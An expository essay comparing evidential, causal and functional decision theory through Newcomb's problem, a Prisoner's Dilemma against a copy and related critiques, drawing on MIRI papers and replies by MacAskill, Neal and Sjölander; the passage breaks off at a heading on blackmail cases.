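# Idealised decision theory tested on blackmail, Newcomb's problem and Death in Damascus

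## What an idealised decision procedure is, and the two standard theories

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person, a firm or a computer program, should choose among acts, given what it believes and wants. The subject goes back to Pascal and Bernoulli, and most people who work on it agree that the agent should estimate how good the results of each act would be and choose the act with the best results. They disagree about what counts as a result of an act. This is usually obvious, but not when something the agent cares about is correlated with its choice but not caused by it. The standard examples involve a predictor, who has forecast the choice, reliably though perhaps not perfectly, and has already acted on the forecast.

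An idealised decision procedure would be a rule that takes a description of a situation and of one agent in it, and returns the best act available to that agent, even when others predict what the agent will do. It serves as a definition, so it does not matter whether any machine could run it. The two standard candidates are evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT). According to EDT, the best act is the one that would be the best news. According to CDT, it is the one whose effects are best in expectation.

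Two papers co-written by Nate Soares argue that neither EDT nor CDT supplies the rule. Soares wrote the first, *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014), with Benja Fallenstein at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation in Berkeley that studies how to make advanced AI safe. It tested both theories as definitions of the best available act and concluded that each sometimes picks the wrong one. MIRI's *New report* (2014) announced the paper that December as the second of six technical reports. A compressed version, Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (2015), followed at a conference on artificial general intelligence in Berlin.

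The second paper, Levinstein and Soares's *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020), pressed the case to philosophers in the *Journal of Philosophy*, using new decision problems. Benjamin Levinstein is a decision theorist who was then at Rutgers and the University of Illinois. The paper also proposed a replacement, functional decision theory, in which the agent asks what would happen if its decision algorithm gave a different output. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares had set out the same theory in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). MIRI's *New paper* introduced a draft of *Cheating Death in Damascus* in 2017, and the journal accepted a revised version in 2019. The accepted manuscript's abstract describes both standard theories as facing "fatal counterexamples". The journal's abstract omits "fatal", which better fits the state of the debate. CDT is still the prevailing view among those who distinguish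 the two theories, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, and CDT's defenders have replies to the cases.

### Why define the best act before looking for it

Soares and Fallenstein came to the question from AI. They were thinking of systems more capable than people, which might meet situations that no programmer had tested or imagined. They used the example of an experiment that Jon Bird and Paul Layzell published in 2002. A genetic algorithm, which improves designs by repeated variation and selection, was set to design a circuit that oscillates. It produced one that used the tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. If the experimenters had run the search on a simulated board without radio waves, they would have got an ordinary oscillator and no hint of the other possibility. Good behaviour under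 test is therefore weak evidence about behaviour elsewhere. Soares and Fallenstein argued that to be confident about untested situations, designers need to know why a method should be expected to choose well, and that they first need to know what choosing well is.

This is why they would accept a rule that nobody can run. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, compared the task with computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the one before and no chess move does. In 1950 Claude Shannon described perfect play as a search through the tree of all possible continuations. No computer can build the whole tree, but practical chess programs approximate it, and it is hard to see how anyone could have justified trusting a chess heuristic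 without reference to the full tree. MIRI's essay on its approach notes that forty-six years passed between Shannon's paper and Deep Blue, the program that beat the human world champion.

Philosophers make a similar distinction between treating "maximise expected utility" as a procedure for making decisions and treating it as a standard for judging them afterwards. It can be a sound standard even where it is unworkable as a procedure.

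Proponents concede some of the argument's limits. The research agenda grants that application has often come before theory, and restricts its claim to settings where mistakes can kill people. MIRI's essay accepts that researchers could have made a lot of progress on neural networks without probability theory. So the argument supports using a definition to gain confidence in a system, but gives no reason to think that capable systems can't be built without one. A definition also wouldn't be enough by itself, since someone would still have to show that a given practical system comes close to it. The chess analogy makes the project look easier than it is, because the rules of chess settle what would happen if White moved the rook, while decision theorists disagree about what would happen if the agent acted otherwise.

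### Credence, utility and expected utility

Both standard theories describe an agent with credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as probabilities, and utilities, which are numbers measuring how much it prefers one outcome to another. A state is a way the world might be in some respect that matters to the choice. An act and a state together fix an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

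The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. Her credence in rain is 0.6. She values being dry and unencumbered at 10, being dry but carrying an umbrella at 5, and getting wet at 0.

| | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 10 | 4 |

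She should take it. The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. If the three outcomes were worth 8, 4 and 2 instead, their order would be the same, but taking the umbrella would score 4 and leaving it would score 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she should leave it. Multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change any verdict.

Rain does not depend on umbrellas, so the walker can use one credence in rain for both rows. Often, though, it is a mistake to use the same credence for every act. The encyclopedia's entry on causal decision theory describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he had better not study. This is a dominance argument, where one act dominates another if it does better in every state of the world. It fails here because studying changes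 the probability of passing. Suppose that passing is worth 10, that studying costs 2, and that the student passes with probability 0.9 if he studies and 0.4 if he does not. Studying then scores 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (−2) = 7, against 4 for not studying.

### The two formulas

Everything now turns on the little word "if" in "the probability that he passes if he studies". Evidential decision theory, which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed, reads it as an ordinary conditional probability. In the notation of the accepted manuscript of *Cheating Death in Damascus*, slightly simplified, the value of an act a is

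U(a) = Σ P(s | a) × u(a, s)

where the sum runs over the states s, and u(a, s) is the utility of the outcome that a and s produce together. P(s | a) is the credence that s obtains and the agent does a, divided by the credence that the agent does a. It answers the question: on learning that I do this, how likely should I think s is?

The causal formula differs in one place:

U(a) = Σ P(s | do(a)) × u(a, s)

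The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and is read using a causal graph, a diagram with a node for each relevant variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences. To evaluate an act, the agent performs an intervention on the graph. It cuts the arrows leading into the node for its own act, sets that node to a, and updates the probabilities of the variables downstream. All other variables keep the probabilities they had.

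The two formulas give the same numbers for the student. Studying and passing are linked only by an arrow from the first to the second. Cutting the arrows into "study" doesn't remove that link, so the probability of a pass is 0.9 under both formulas. Levinstein and Soares point out that the theories agree whenever the agent's act causes every correlation between it and the rest of the world, as it does in most situations.

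A small change to the umbrella story makes the two theories disagree. Suppose that low air pressure, which tends to bring rain, also makes the walker cautious and so more likely to pack the umbrella. She takes it with probability 0.6, and the probability of rain is 0.8 given that she takes it and 0.3 given that she leaves it. Her overall credence in rain is still 0.6. The causal formula still favours taking the umbrella by 5 to 4, because the intervention cuts the arrow from air pressure to packing. The evidential formula now favours leaving it, which scores 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7, against 5 for taking it. Leaving the umbrella scores higher because it is evidence of dry weather, even though it has no effect on the weather.

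Ellery Eells defended evidential theory against examples like this one by arguing that an agent who knows her own beliefs and desires can usually detect the influence at work. If the walker notices her mood, and the air pressure affects her packing only through it, then her packing gives her no further evidence about rain, and the evidential formula also ranks taking the umbrella higher. The defence depends on how well agents know themselves, and critics such as David Lewis replied that a theory of rational choice should also cover agents who lack that self-knowledge.

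Graphs are only one way of stating CDT. Robert Stalnaker, and after him Allan Gibbard and William Harper, used the probability of the conditional "if I were to do a, then s would obtain". Lewis divided the possibilities into "dependency hypotheses", each a full account of how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what it does. The versions agree in cases that meet their background assumptions, and Levinstein and Soares adopt Pearl's graphical version for ease of exposition. An agent unsure which graph is correct can give each candidate a credence, compute the formula on each, and average the results using those credences. Some philosophers doubt that the graphs add anything. In *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, Wolfgang Schwarz raises three problems for the interventionist version and suggests that repairing them leads more or less back to Lewis's. Others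 find graphs useful for comparing theories. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) built a taxonomy of decision theories on an extended kind of causal graph.

### What a deterministic agent would have done

To apply either formula, the agent must suppose that it performs each act on the list, including those it will not perform. Soares and Fallenstein think the whole difficulty of the subject lies in that step, and they illustrate it with a deterministic agent in a deterministic world. In their example, a program with fixed code, running in fixed surroundings, is going to output "left". To judge whether "left" was the best choice, an idealised procedure also needs a score for "right". But the program cannot output "right" in those surroundings, so a world in which it does must differ from the actual one somewhere. The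 code or the input might be different, a stray particle might have flipped a bit, or the same code might somehow have produced another result. These worlds may not be equally good for the agent, and the description of the problem does not specify which one to score.

Soares and Fallenstein take the list of available acts as given. They think the remaining problem requires a theory of counterfactual reasoning, that is, of what would be the case if something false were true, and they hold that no satisfactory theory exists. On this view, EDT and CDT both require maximising expected utility but make different proposals about counterfactuals.

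The worry also arises outside the study of programs. Arif Ahmed argued in 2013 that CDT gives bad advice to an agent who believes the universe is deterministic. Some philosophers, including Adam Elga and Boris Kment, have since proposed amendments to CDT, while others, including James Joyce, have defended it as it stands.

### Dividing by zero, and the cosmic ray

EDT cannot rank an agent's acts if it is given an accurate enough description of a deterministic world. The conditional probability P(s | a) has the probability of a as its denominator, and under such a description every act the agent will not perform has probability zero. P(s | a) is then undefined for those acts, so the formula gives a value only to the act the agent will take.

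One can avoid the zero by making the agent uncertain about what it will do. Soares and Fallenstein call this unsatisfactory, but it deserves more discussion than they give it, because philosophers have argued about such uncertainty for decades. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi held that someone deliberating freely should assign no probabilities to the acts under deliberation. If they are right, Jeffrey's fraction is undefined for every such act, which is a worse problem for EDT than the zeros. Joyce took the opposite view. On his account, a deliberating agent who regards herself as free need not fit her beliefs about her own acts to her prior evidence about what she would do. An evidential theorist could use this to say that, from the agent's perspective, no act under deliberation has probability zero until she has decided.

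That seems a fair answer for a person making a decision, but it is less clear that it helps with the task Soares and Fallenstein set. Their procedure takes a description of the world and has to identify the best act for an agent in it. The better the description, the more firmly it fixes what the agent will do, and it would be odd if a definition of the best act worked only when the description left that out.

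The next example is meant to show that adding chance to the world removes the zeros without curing the problem. An agent is almost certain to take a poor act, and will take the best one only if cosmic rays hit its hardware and disturb its working. If it takes the best act, then, it has been damaged and would give up a lot to be reset. Suppose the best act is worth 10, the poor one is worth 8, and the damage subtracts 5. The evidential formula values the best act at 10 − 5 = 5, because the rays must have struck if the agent takes it. It values the poor act at very close to 8, because the rays almost certainly have not struck if the agent takes that one, so the poor act ranks higher. The causal formula uses the same tiny probability of damage for both acts, since choosing an act does not cause cosmic rays. It therefore ranks the best act higher, at slightly under 10 against slightly under 8.

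The example is awkward for EDT because the agent need not be mistaken about itself. If it follows the evidential formula, it takes the poor act, and only a malfunction would make it do anything else. Had it started out thinking that it might well take the best act in good working order, the same formula would have favoured the best act, and that belief would also have proved correct. So the verdict can depend on what the agent expects of itself. Soares and Fallenstein trace the fault to the conditional probability, which reflects correlations with whatever might in fact lead the agent to act in a certain way. Those correlations are no guide to what the act would achieve.

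### Finding the act in a physical world

CDT avoids both difficulties. It does not need a probability for the act, because a causal model specifies how each variable responds to every setting of its causes, including settings that never occur. The cosmic ray is a cause of the act, and intervening on the act cuts the links from its causes, so the intervention does not change the probability of a cosmic ray. Soares and Fallenstein accept all this, and add that statisticians who use potential outcomes and AI engineers who use decision networks are reasoning in the same causal way under other names.

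Their first complaint is that CDT is underspecified. The formula presupposes a graph in which the agent's act is a single node, but an accurate description of the world contains no such node. It contains transistors, or neurons, or particles, whose joint behaviour people summarise as "the agent paid" or "the agent refused". Somebody has to decide which part of this counts as the act. That is easy for a person handing over money, but much harder for a program spread over several machines, where it is unclear which events belong to the agent and which to its surroundings.

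Once someone has drawn the line, the graph treats the act as a unit and leaves out its parts, which may matter. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that can overheat and whose acts take different amounts of computation. An act that looks best in the simplified graph might need so much computation that it would damage the machine, and the graph leaves out the transistors that produce the heat. The modeller can add a node for temperature, but then has to know beforehand which physical details will matter. The modeller also has to say what it means to set the act by hand when the intervention cuts the act off from the computation that would normally produce it and from the heat that goes with that computation.

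They present this as a gap rather than a refutation. They think graphs could plausibly represent such problems, but that it is not yet obvious how. A causal theorist could also use Lewis's version, which has no nodes to locate. However, it takes as given the facts about what depends causally on the agent's acts, and for the overheating machine those are the facts in question. None of this does much harm in everyday use, because people who use causal models choose their variables to suit the problem and usually choose well. But a definition meant to apply to any agent in any environment cannot rely on a modeller's judgement.

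## Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy

In Newcomb's problem, an agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only box B (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor has already forecast the choice and gone away. She put the million in box B if she expected the agent to one-box, and left it empty if she expected the agent to two-box. Her forecasts are right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make, and the agent knows all of this. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969.

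| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose that the agent's utility is simply the money. To apply EDT, she weights each row by the probabilities that go with that act. If she takes only box B, it is 99% likely to be full, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If she takes both, box B is only 1% likely to be full, so two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. EDT favours one-boxing by a wide margin. (As before, EDT's formula works only if she starts out giving each act some probability.)

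The predictor does not have to be nearly this accurate for EDT to recommend one-boxing. Let r be her accuracy. One-boxing is then worth $1,000,000 × r, and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × (1 − r) + $1,000. The first figure is larger when 2,000,000r > 1,001,000, so EDT recommends one-boxing whenever r > 0.5005. The threshold is so low because the million is a thousand times the sure $1,000. If it were only ten times the sure amount, the threshold would be 0.55. The statistician Radford Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, points out that Nozick expected disagreement only when the predictor was almost certain to be right, and presumed that at 60% everyone would take both boxes. But EDT still recommends one-boxing at 60%, where it values one box at $600,000 and two at $401,000.

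CDT gives the opposite answer and recommends two-boxing. The agent's choice cannot affect a forecast that the predictor made yesterday, so an intervention on the choice does not change the probability q that box B is full. One-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × q and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × q + $1,000, so two-boxing is $1,000 better whatever q is. This is a dominance argument like the one that misled the student, but it avoids his mistake because taking a box does not change what is in it. Nozick illustrated this with a friend who can see inside box B but may not speak. Whether the box is full or empty, she will hope that you take both.

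An agent who reasons this way should expect the predictor to have foreseen it. She will put q at about 0.01, and so value two-boxing at $11,000 and one-boxing at $10,000. She will then take both boxes and usually go home with $1,000.

### Playing against a copy

Soares and Fallenstein present the same conflict without any boxes. Two identical deterministic programs play a Prisoner's Dilemma once. Each knows that the other is identical, and they cannot communicate. Each must cooperate or defect, and the payoffs to the program choosing the row are these:

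| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

Neither program's choice affects the other's, so under CDT each assigns a fixed probability p to the other cooperating. Cooperation is worth 2p, and defection is worth 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1. Defection is better by 1 whatever p is, so both programs defect and get 1 each, when they would have got 2 each by cooperating.

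Many decision theorists accept this result and hold that defecting against one's own copy is rational. Soares and Fallenstein object that the calculation relies on outcomes that cannot occur. Identical deterministic programs in identical situations do the same thing, so either both get 2 or both get 1, and neither can get 3 or 0. They concede that CDT gives the right advice to someone who can rewrite one program after the copying and before the play, because that person could make one defect while the other cooperated. But someone writing the code that both copies will run should make it cooperate, and in their view an agent playing against its copy should cooperate too.

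A common objection is that people hardly ever meet exact copies of themselves. Soares and Fallenstein reply that the match need not be perfect, and that it would still be prudent to cooperate with an opponent who will do the same as you 90% of the time. To check this evidentially, let m be the probability that the other player's choice matches yours. Your expected payoff is 2m given that you cooperate, and 1 × m + 3 × (1 − m) = 3 − 2m given that you defect. Cooperation has the higher expected payoff when 4m > 3, so m must exceed 0.75. At 90%, the expected payoffs are 1.8 for cooperating and 1.2 for defecting. Soares and Fallenstein also suggest that such a match could arise without copying if an AI system played against its own programmers, who know its workings well enough to predict its choice 90% of the time.

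The threshold is much higher than in Newcomb's problem only because the payoffs are different. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, both players get $1,000,000 if they both cooperate and $1,000 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. These are the same four amounts as in Newcomb's problem, and the threshold is again 50.05%. David Lewis argued in 1979 that the two problems are the same, because each prisoner faces a Newcomb problem in which the other prisoner's choice serves as the prediction.

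### Functional decision theory

Functional decision theory (FDT) also recommends cooperating with a copy, but its reasoning is closer to CDT's than to EDT's. The agent thinks of herself as running an algorithm that takes her beliefs, aims and observations and returns an act. She asks what would happen if the algorithm returned each act. If it returned "cooperate", her copy would cooperate too, since it runs the same algorithm on the same inputs, and she would get 2. If it returned "defect", both would defect and she would get 1, so she cooperates.

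This reasoning relies on subjunctive dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares explain it with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. Nothing passes between them, but if both work properly, both will show 7336 because they compute the same sum. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of each subjunctively depends on that function. Causal dependence is a special case. For example, a scribe who writes down whatever a calculator shows would have written something else if it had shown something else. A coincidental match does not count as subjunctive dependence. If both calculators happen to be pink, the second would still have been pink if somebody had bought a green one in place of the first.

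In the notation used earlier for EDT and CDT, FDT's formula is

U(a) = Σ P(s | do(FDT(P, G) = a)) × u(a, s)

Here P is the agent's credences and G is her graph of what depends on what. The variable FDT(P, G) in that graph represents the output of her algorithm when run on P and G. The formula has the same form as CDT's, with an intervention and a sum over states, but the agent sets the variable for her algorithm's output instead of the one for her physical act. *Cheating Death in Damascus* advises, "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action." When she sets the output, everything that depends on it changes too, wherever and whenever it happens.

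The two graphs for Newcomb's problem make the difference easier to see. In CDT's graph, the agent's predisposition influences both her act and the prediction. When she intervenes on the act, she cuts the arrow leading into it, and the prediction stays as it was. In FDT's graph, the algorithm's output takes the place of the predisposition:

```
FDT(P, G)  →  prediction  →  box B  →  payoff
FDT(P, G)  →  act  →  payoff
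```

The agent now intervenes at the top, so the change passes down both lines. Box B is 99% likely to be full if the output is "one box", because the predictor will very probably have foreseen it, and 1% likely if the output is "two boxes". The expected values are $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, the same as under EDT.

FDT and EDT recommend different actions when a correlation has nothing to do with the agent's reasoning. The standard example is the smoking lesion, set in an imaginary world where smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer, so smokers get cancer more often. Applied in the simplest way, EDT advises an agent against smoking because it would be evidence that she has the lesion. CDT and FDT both advise her to smoke if she enjoys it, because the lesion does not compute anything about her choice and its presence does not depend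 on what her algorithm returns.

Gibbard and Harper had argued that nobody could consistently one-box and also smoke, since in both problems something beyond the agent's control has already settled whether she gets the large prize. Yudkowsky and Soares reply with a test that a causal theorist ought to accept. A follower of CDT would take a binding commitment to one-box if it took effect before the predictor made her forecast, because it would cause the predictor to fill the box. She would refuse a binding commitment not to smoke, because it would not affect the lesion. So even by causal standards, a predictor differs from a lesion in a way that matters to somebody planning ahead. The test does not show that the difference still matters after the prediction has been made, and CDT and FDT disagree about that.

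An FDT agent who knows that she is going to one-box is 99% sure that the million is in the box, but this doesn't give her a reason to take the other $1,000 as well. She is confident that the box is full only because she is not going to take both. To evaluate taking both, she has to suppose that her algorithm returns "two boxes", and on that supposition the predictor would have foreseen it and left the box empty.

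That supposition is also the theory's weakest point. An algorithm's output for given inputs is a matter of logic, so supposing that it returns something else is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares considered having the agent ask "what if I used a different decision function?" instead, but this fails because the predictor studied the function she actually has. For the forecast to match her choice, she would have to imagine the predictor treating her actual function as though it behaved like the replacement, which is the same impossible supposition. Levinstein and Soares grant that nobody has a full theory of such logical counterfactuals. They rely on it being clear, in the cases they discuss, which things would change together. That is hard to dispute for two copies of one program, but much less so for a predictor who is nothing like a copy.

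### The argument from wealth

If a hundred people one-box, a hundred two-box, and the predictor is 99% accurate, the one-boxers leave with about $99 million in total and the two-boxers with about $1.1 million. One-boxers point to this difference when they taunt two-boxers with the question "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?"

In "Why Ain'cha Rich?" (1981), Lewis answered this taunt by arguing that the two-boxers never had a chance at the million. By the time they chose, the opaque box was already empty for almost all of them, so taking it alone would have left them with nothing. The predictor had set the million aside for people she expected to choose irrationally, so it is no surprise that they end up richer, and their wealth does not show that they chose well. James Joyce defends two-boxing in the same way.

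Yudkowsky and Soares accept that followers of a bad theory can do well in a particular problem. Their example is "alphabetical decision theory", on which the agent picks whichever act comes first in the alphabet. If a predictor pays a fortune to everyone who follows that rule and punishes everyone else, its followers will prosper, but that doesn't make the rule any better. Yudkowsky and Soares have two objections to dismissing one-boxers' success in Newcomb's problem in the same way. The first is that doing so assumes what is in dispute. We already know that alphabetical decision theory is foolish because of what it recommends in other problems, and EDT's recommendation about the lesion might likewise convince us that its success in Newcomb's problem is a fluke. But FDT and CDT give the same answer about the lesion, so the charge that FDT is irrational has to rest on one-boxing itself. The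 second objection is that Newcomb's predictor considers only what people will do, so anyone who predictably takes one box gets the million, however they reason.

I think the reply succeeds against the word "irrational" and leaves Lewis's main point standing.

One-boxers and two-boxers agree on the figures but disagree about which comparison measures the success of a decision theory. One-boxers compare everyone who took one box with everyone who took both. Lewis compares people who faced the same contents, and among those the two-boxers are always $1,000 ahead. The disagreement becomes sharper when the boxes are transparent and the agent can see what she is turning down.

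### Where the predictor's accuracy comes from

Neal thinks the debate has lasted so long because people argue about a predictor without asking how she makes her predictions. His paper describes one who needs no unusual powers. She sorts people into categories, using facts such as education, height or brain volume, and finds out how often people in each category one-box. In one example, 80% of people belong to a category in which 5% one-box, and the other 20% belong to a category in which 55% do. The predictor forecasts one-boxing for everybody in the smaller category, and with probability 0.139 for each person in the larger one. She is then right about 77% of the time for both one-boxers and two-boxers. Finding out the rates would take no new technology, but it would take some deceit, since she would first have to stage the problem for people who wrongly believed that she already had a record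 of success.

At 77% accuracy, one-boxing has an expected value of $770,000 under EDT and two-boxing $231,000, so EDT still conflicts with CDT. The conflict would disappear for a participant who knew her own category and the forecasting rule. She would already know the chance that box B was full, and her choice would give her no further evidence about it, so EDT would also recommend taking both boxes.

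Neal holds that one should take both boxes from this predictor in any case. He first considers an "impersonal" version of the problem, in which the predictor makes the same forecast for everybody, based on what most people do. Participants know the size of the majority, say 80%, but not which choice it makes. A participant who regards herself as typical will take her own choice as evidence of the majority's, so EDT values one-boxing at $800,000 and two-boxing at $201,000. Yet box B has the same contents for everyone, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers. The argument from wealth now favours two-boxing, while EDT still recommends one-boxing.

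This case is awkward for EDT, but it does less damage to one-boxing in the original problem, where one-boxers do leave richer. Neal needs a further step to justify taking both boxes there. He argues that if you knew exactly which influences connected your choice with the predictor's data, you would take both boxes. Since that holds for every possible set of influences, you should also take both when you don't know which set is real. Arif Ahmed had already objected to a similar argument by John Pollock, on the grounds that the agent's choice is evidence about the box before she learns about the influences but not afterwards, so she faces two different problems that may have different answers. Neal's step will persuade only those who already doubt that evidence can be a reason to act when the act changes nothing.

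Neal reaches the opposite verdict for a predictor who is almost never wrong. He thinks that accuracy such as 99.99% would require a detailed simulation of the participant's thoughts. If the right kind of processing is enough for consciousness, as functionalists believe, the simulated participant is also conscious, and you cannot tell whether you are the simulation or the person. Suppose you give each possibility a probability of one half, and would care about the person's winnings even if you were the simulation. If you are the person, one-boxing costs you $1,000. If you are the simulation, it causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the box. One-boxing therefore gains 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500 on average, so CDT recommends it. Neal concludes that the strong appeal of one-boxing against a near-perfect predictor does not count against CDT. His conclusion depends on a contested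 view of consciousness and on the simulation caring about somebody else's money, but if both are granted, CDT recommends the same choice as FDT.

Neal adds a complication for anyone who treats the person and the simulation as a single decision-maker. If the predictor runs three simulations and goes by the majority, the best plan is to one-box with a probability of about 0.9998, which is worth eight cents more than one-boxing for certain. The person and the simulations may then choose differently, so Neal rejects the idea that they must all act alike. An FDT agent could perhaps handle this case if her algorithm returned a probability instead of an act. The copies would then share the same probability and differ only in the random outcome.

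In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) asks whether the predictor's forecasts would change if people changed their decision theory. He takes the position of a policy-maker who can decide, perhaps through education, which theory a whole population follows, and who wants the highest average payoff. In his model, the agent's decision theory is a variable that may influence both the prediction and the act. If everyone follows CDT, everyone two-boxes and gains the sure $1,000. But the predictor may then be more likely to forecast two-boxing than if everyone followed EDT. If that probability rises by Δ, the population loses an average of $1,000,000 × Δ per person, so CDT earns more than EDT only if Δ is below 0.001.

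The size of Δ depends on what the predictor observes. It could be close to 1 if she watches eye movements or neural activity that the agent's way of reasoning affects. If she uses only age, sex and education, teaching people a new theory will not change her predictions, so Δ is zero and CDT earns $1,000 more. One-boxing is therefore not always the more profitable policy, even when the predictor has a good record. When her accuracy r comes entirely from her response to people's decision theories, Δ equals r − (1 − r), or 2r − 1, which exceeds 0.001 when r exceeds 0.5005. EDT then starts to earn more at the same accuracy at which it starts to recommend one-boxing. When her accuracy has other sources, these two thresholds can differ widely.

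Sjölander also assumes that theories recommending the same act lead to the same forecasts, so in his model, if FDT recommended one-boxing, its followers would earn the same as EDT's. A causal theorist can accept all of this. The result concerns which theory would earn people the most if they were taught it before the predictor examines them, and Lewis never denied that being the sort of person who one-boxes could be profitable.

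### A predictor who goes by nationality

The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) that FDT may not recommend one-boxing as often as its supporters would like, because a predictor can be accurate without running your algorithm or anything like it. Perhaps Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box, and the predictor knows only which you are. Or perhaps she has painted box A in your favourite colour, knowing that you will find it hard to leave behind. In either case she can do better than chance, which is enough for a Newcomb problem. On the most natural reading, FDT treats the connection between her prediction and your choice as mere correlation and recommends taking both boxes. MacAskill thinks that most ways of predicting people are of this sort, so FDT would two-box in most Newcomb problems, even though the appeal of one-boxing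 was supposed to be a reason for adopting it.

Levinstein and Soares had accepted a verdict of this kind. In their example, 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes, and the agent knows that she has blue eyes and that the predictor looked only at eye colour. They say that she should take both boxes, because the prediction does not depend on her algorithm. She can already infer that box B is almost certainly empty, so her choice gives her no further evidence and EDT agrees with FDT. MacAskill's example could be made harder for them than this. Neal's predictor by categories is a harder test, because the participants do not know which category they are in. EDT recommends taking one box there, while FDT, like CDT, would seem to recommend taking both. Neal's is also the version of the problem that somebody could actually stage.

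MacAskill objects that this gives up too much. People drawn to one-boxing do not usually ask first whether the predictor ran a simulation or consulted a table. Abram Demski, then a researcher at MIRI, replied in comments on the essay that it isn't clear one should want to one-box against such crude methods. He proposed one-boxing only when the prediction depends on the agent's algorithm, and not when the choice is only evidence about the prediction. That position is consistent, and Sjölander's result offers some support for it, since a predictor who goes by birthplace would not change its predictions if people began to reason differently. But the argument from wealth then cannot be FDT's whole case, because one-boxers are richer on average against a predictor who goes by categories, and the FDT agent still takes both boxes.

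Demski also sympathised with the worry that FDT might two-box too often, and sketched how dependence might reach further than it first appears. Suppose that one Scot in ten read a certain fairy tale as a child, and that the tale explains why they, and you, take both boxes. If your reasoning had come out differently, theirs might have too, and the figures for Scots would have shifted a little, though probably not enough to change the forecast. Levinstein and Soares go further in another example, where the predictor consults an appointment book that reliably lists what the agent will do. They hold that the book's entry depends on her algorithm, even though the predictor knows nothing of how she thinks. It is hard to say why a reliable book depends on her algorithm while a reliable table of eye colours does not. One can answer that the entry would have been different if she had been going to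 choose differently, but a theory of subjunctive dependence is supposed to supply that counterfactual.

### Jumps between correlation and prediction

MacAskill's next objection starts from the lack of a sharp line between a statistical regularity and a prediction. Suppose a physical condition, like the lesion, inclines people to one-box and also causes money to appear in box B through some blind mechanism. FDT recommends two-boxing. Now suppose instead that another person notices the condition, infers that you will one-box, and puts the money in. MacAskill presumes that FDT's supporters would now recommend one-boxing, and he finds it arbitrary that the recommendation should depend on whether the causal chain includes someone's reasoning. The eye-colour example suggests that they need not recommend one-boxing here, because in that example a person also acts on what a physical trait indicates,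 and Levinstein and Soares still take both boxes.

MacAskill has another version that is harder to dismiss. It starts with the blind mechanism and makes it slightly more complicated at each step, until it becomes a full predictor that models the agent's reasoning. FDT recommends taking two boxes at the start and one at the end, so some minute physical change must reverse its advice, which MacAskill finds very hard to believe.

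Defenders of FDT reply that the best policy can change abruptly even when the facts behind it vary smoothly. Demski points out that this happens under every theory that maximises expected utility. If one act is worth 1 and another is worth 0.999, a small change in the second can reverse the recommendation. The recommendation can also reverse under CDT when an agent is unsure which of two causal structures she is in and her probabilities shift slightly.

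Suppose an agent facing Newcomb's boxes gives a probability of w to the forecast depending on her algorithm. If it does, one-boxing is better by $990,000 − $11,000 = $979,000. If it does not, two-boxing is better by $1,000. One-boxing has the higher expected value when 979,000w > 1,000(1 − w), that is, when w is greater than 1 in 980. The advice reverses at that point, but the two acts are equally good there, so an agent slightly on the wrong side of the line loses almost nothing. An FDT agent who thinks there is even a 1% chance that the predictor has modelled her reasoning should one-box, so she will two-box only when she is very sure that the predictor is relying on something like a table.

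This answers the objection for agents who are uncertain about the mechanism, but in MacAskill's series the agent may know exactly how it works at every step. If subjunctive dependence is all or nothing, one-boxing then goes from being $1,000 worse to being as much as $979,000 better in a single step, and the reply about equally good acts does not cover that jump. The reply would work if dependence came in degrees, because the advantage of one-boxing would then grow gradually as the mechanism came to resemble the agent's reasoning. Levinstein and Soares say that FDT needs a notion of similarity between algorithms, which might provide the degrees, but they leave it to future work. MacAskill doubts that there is even a fact about whether two physical systems run the same algorithm, and without such a fact the degrees would not measure anything.

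## Blackmail that depends on a prediction: the virus cases

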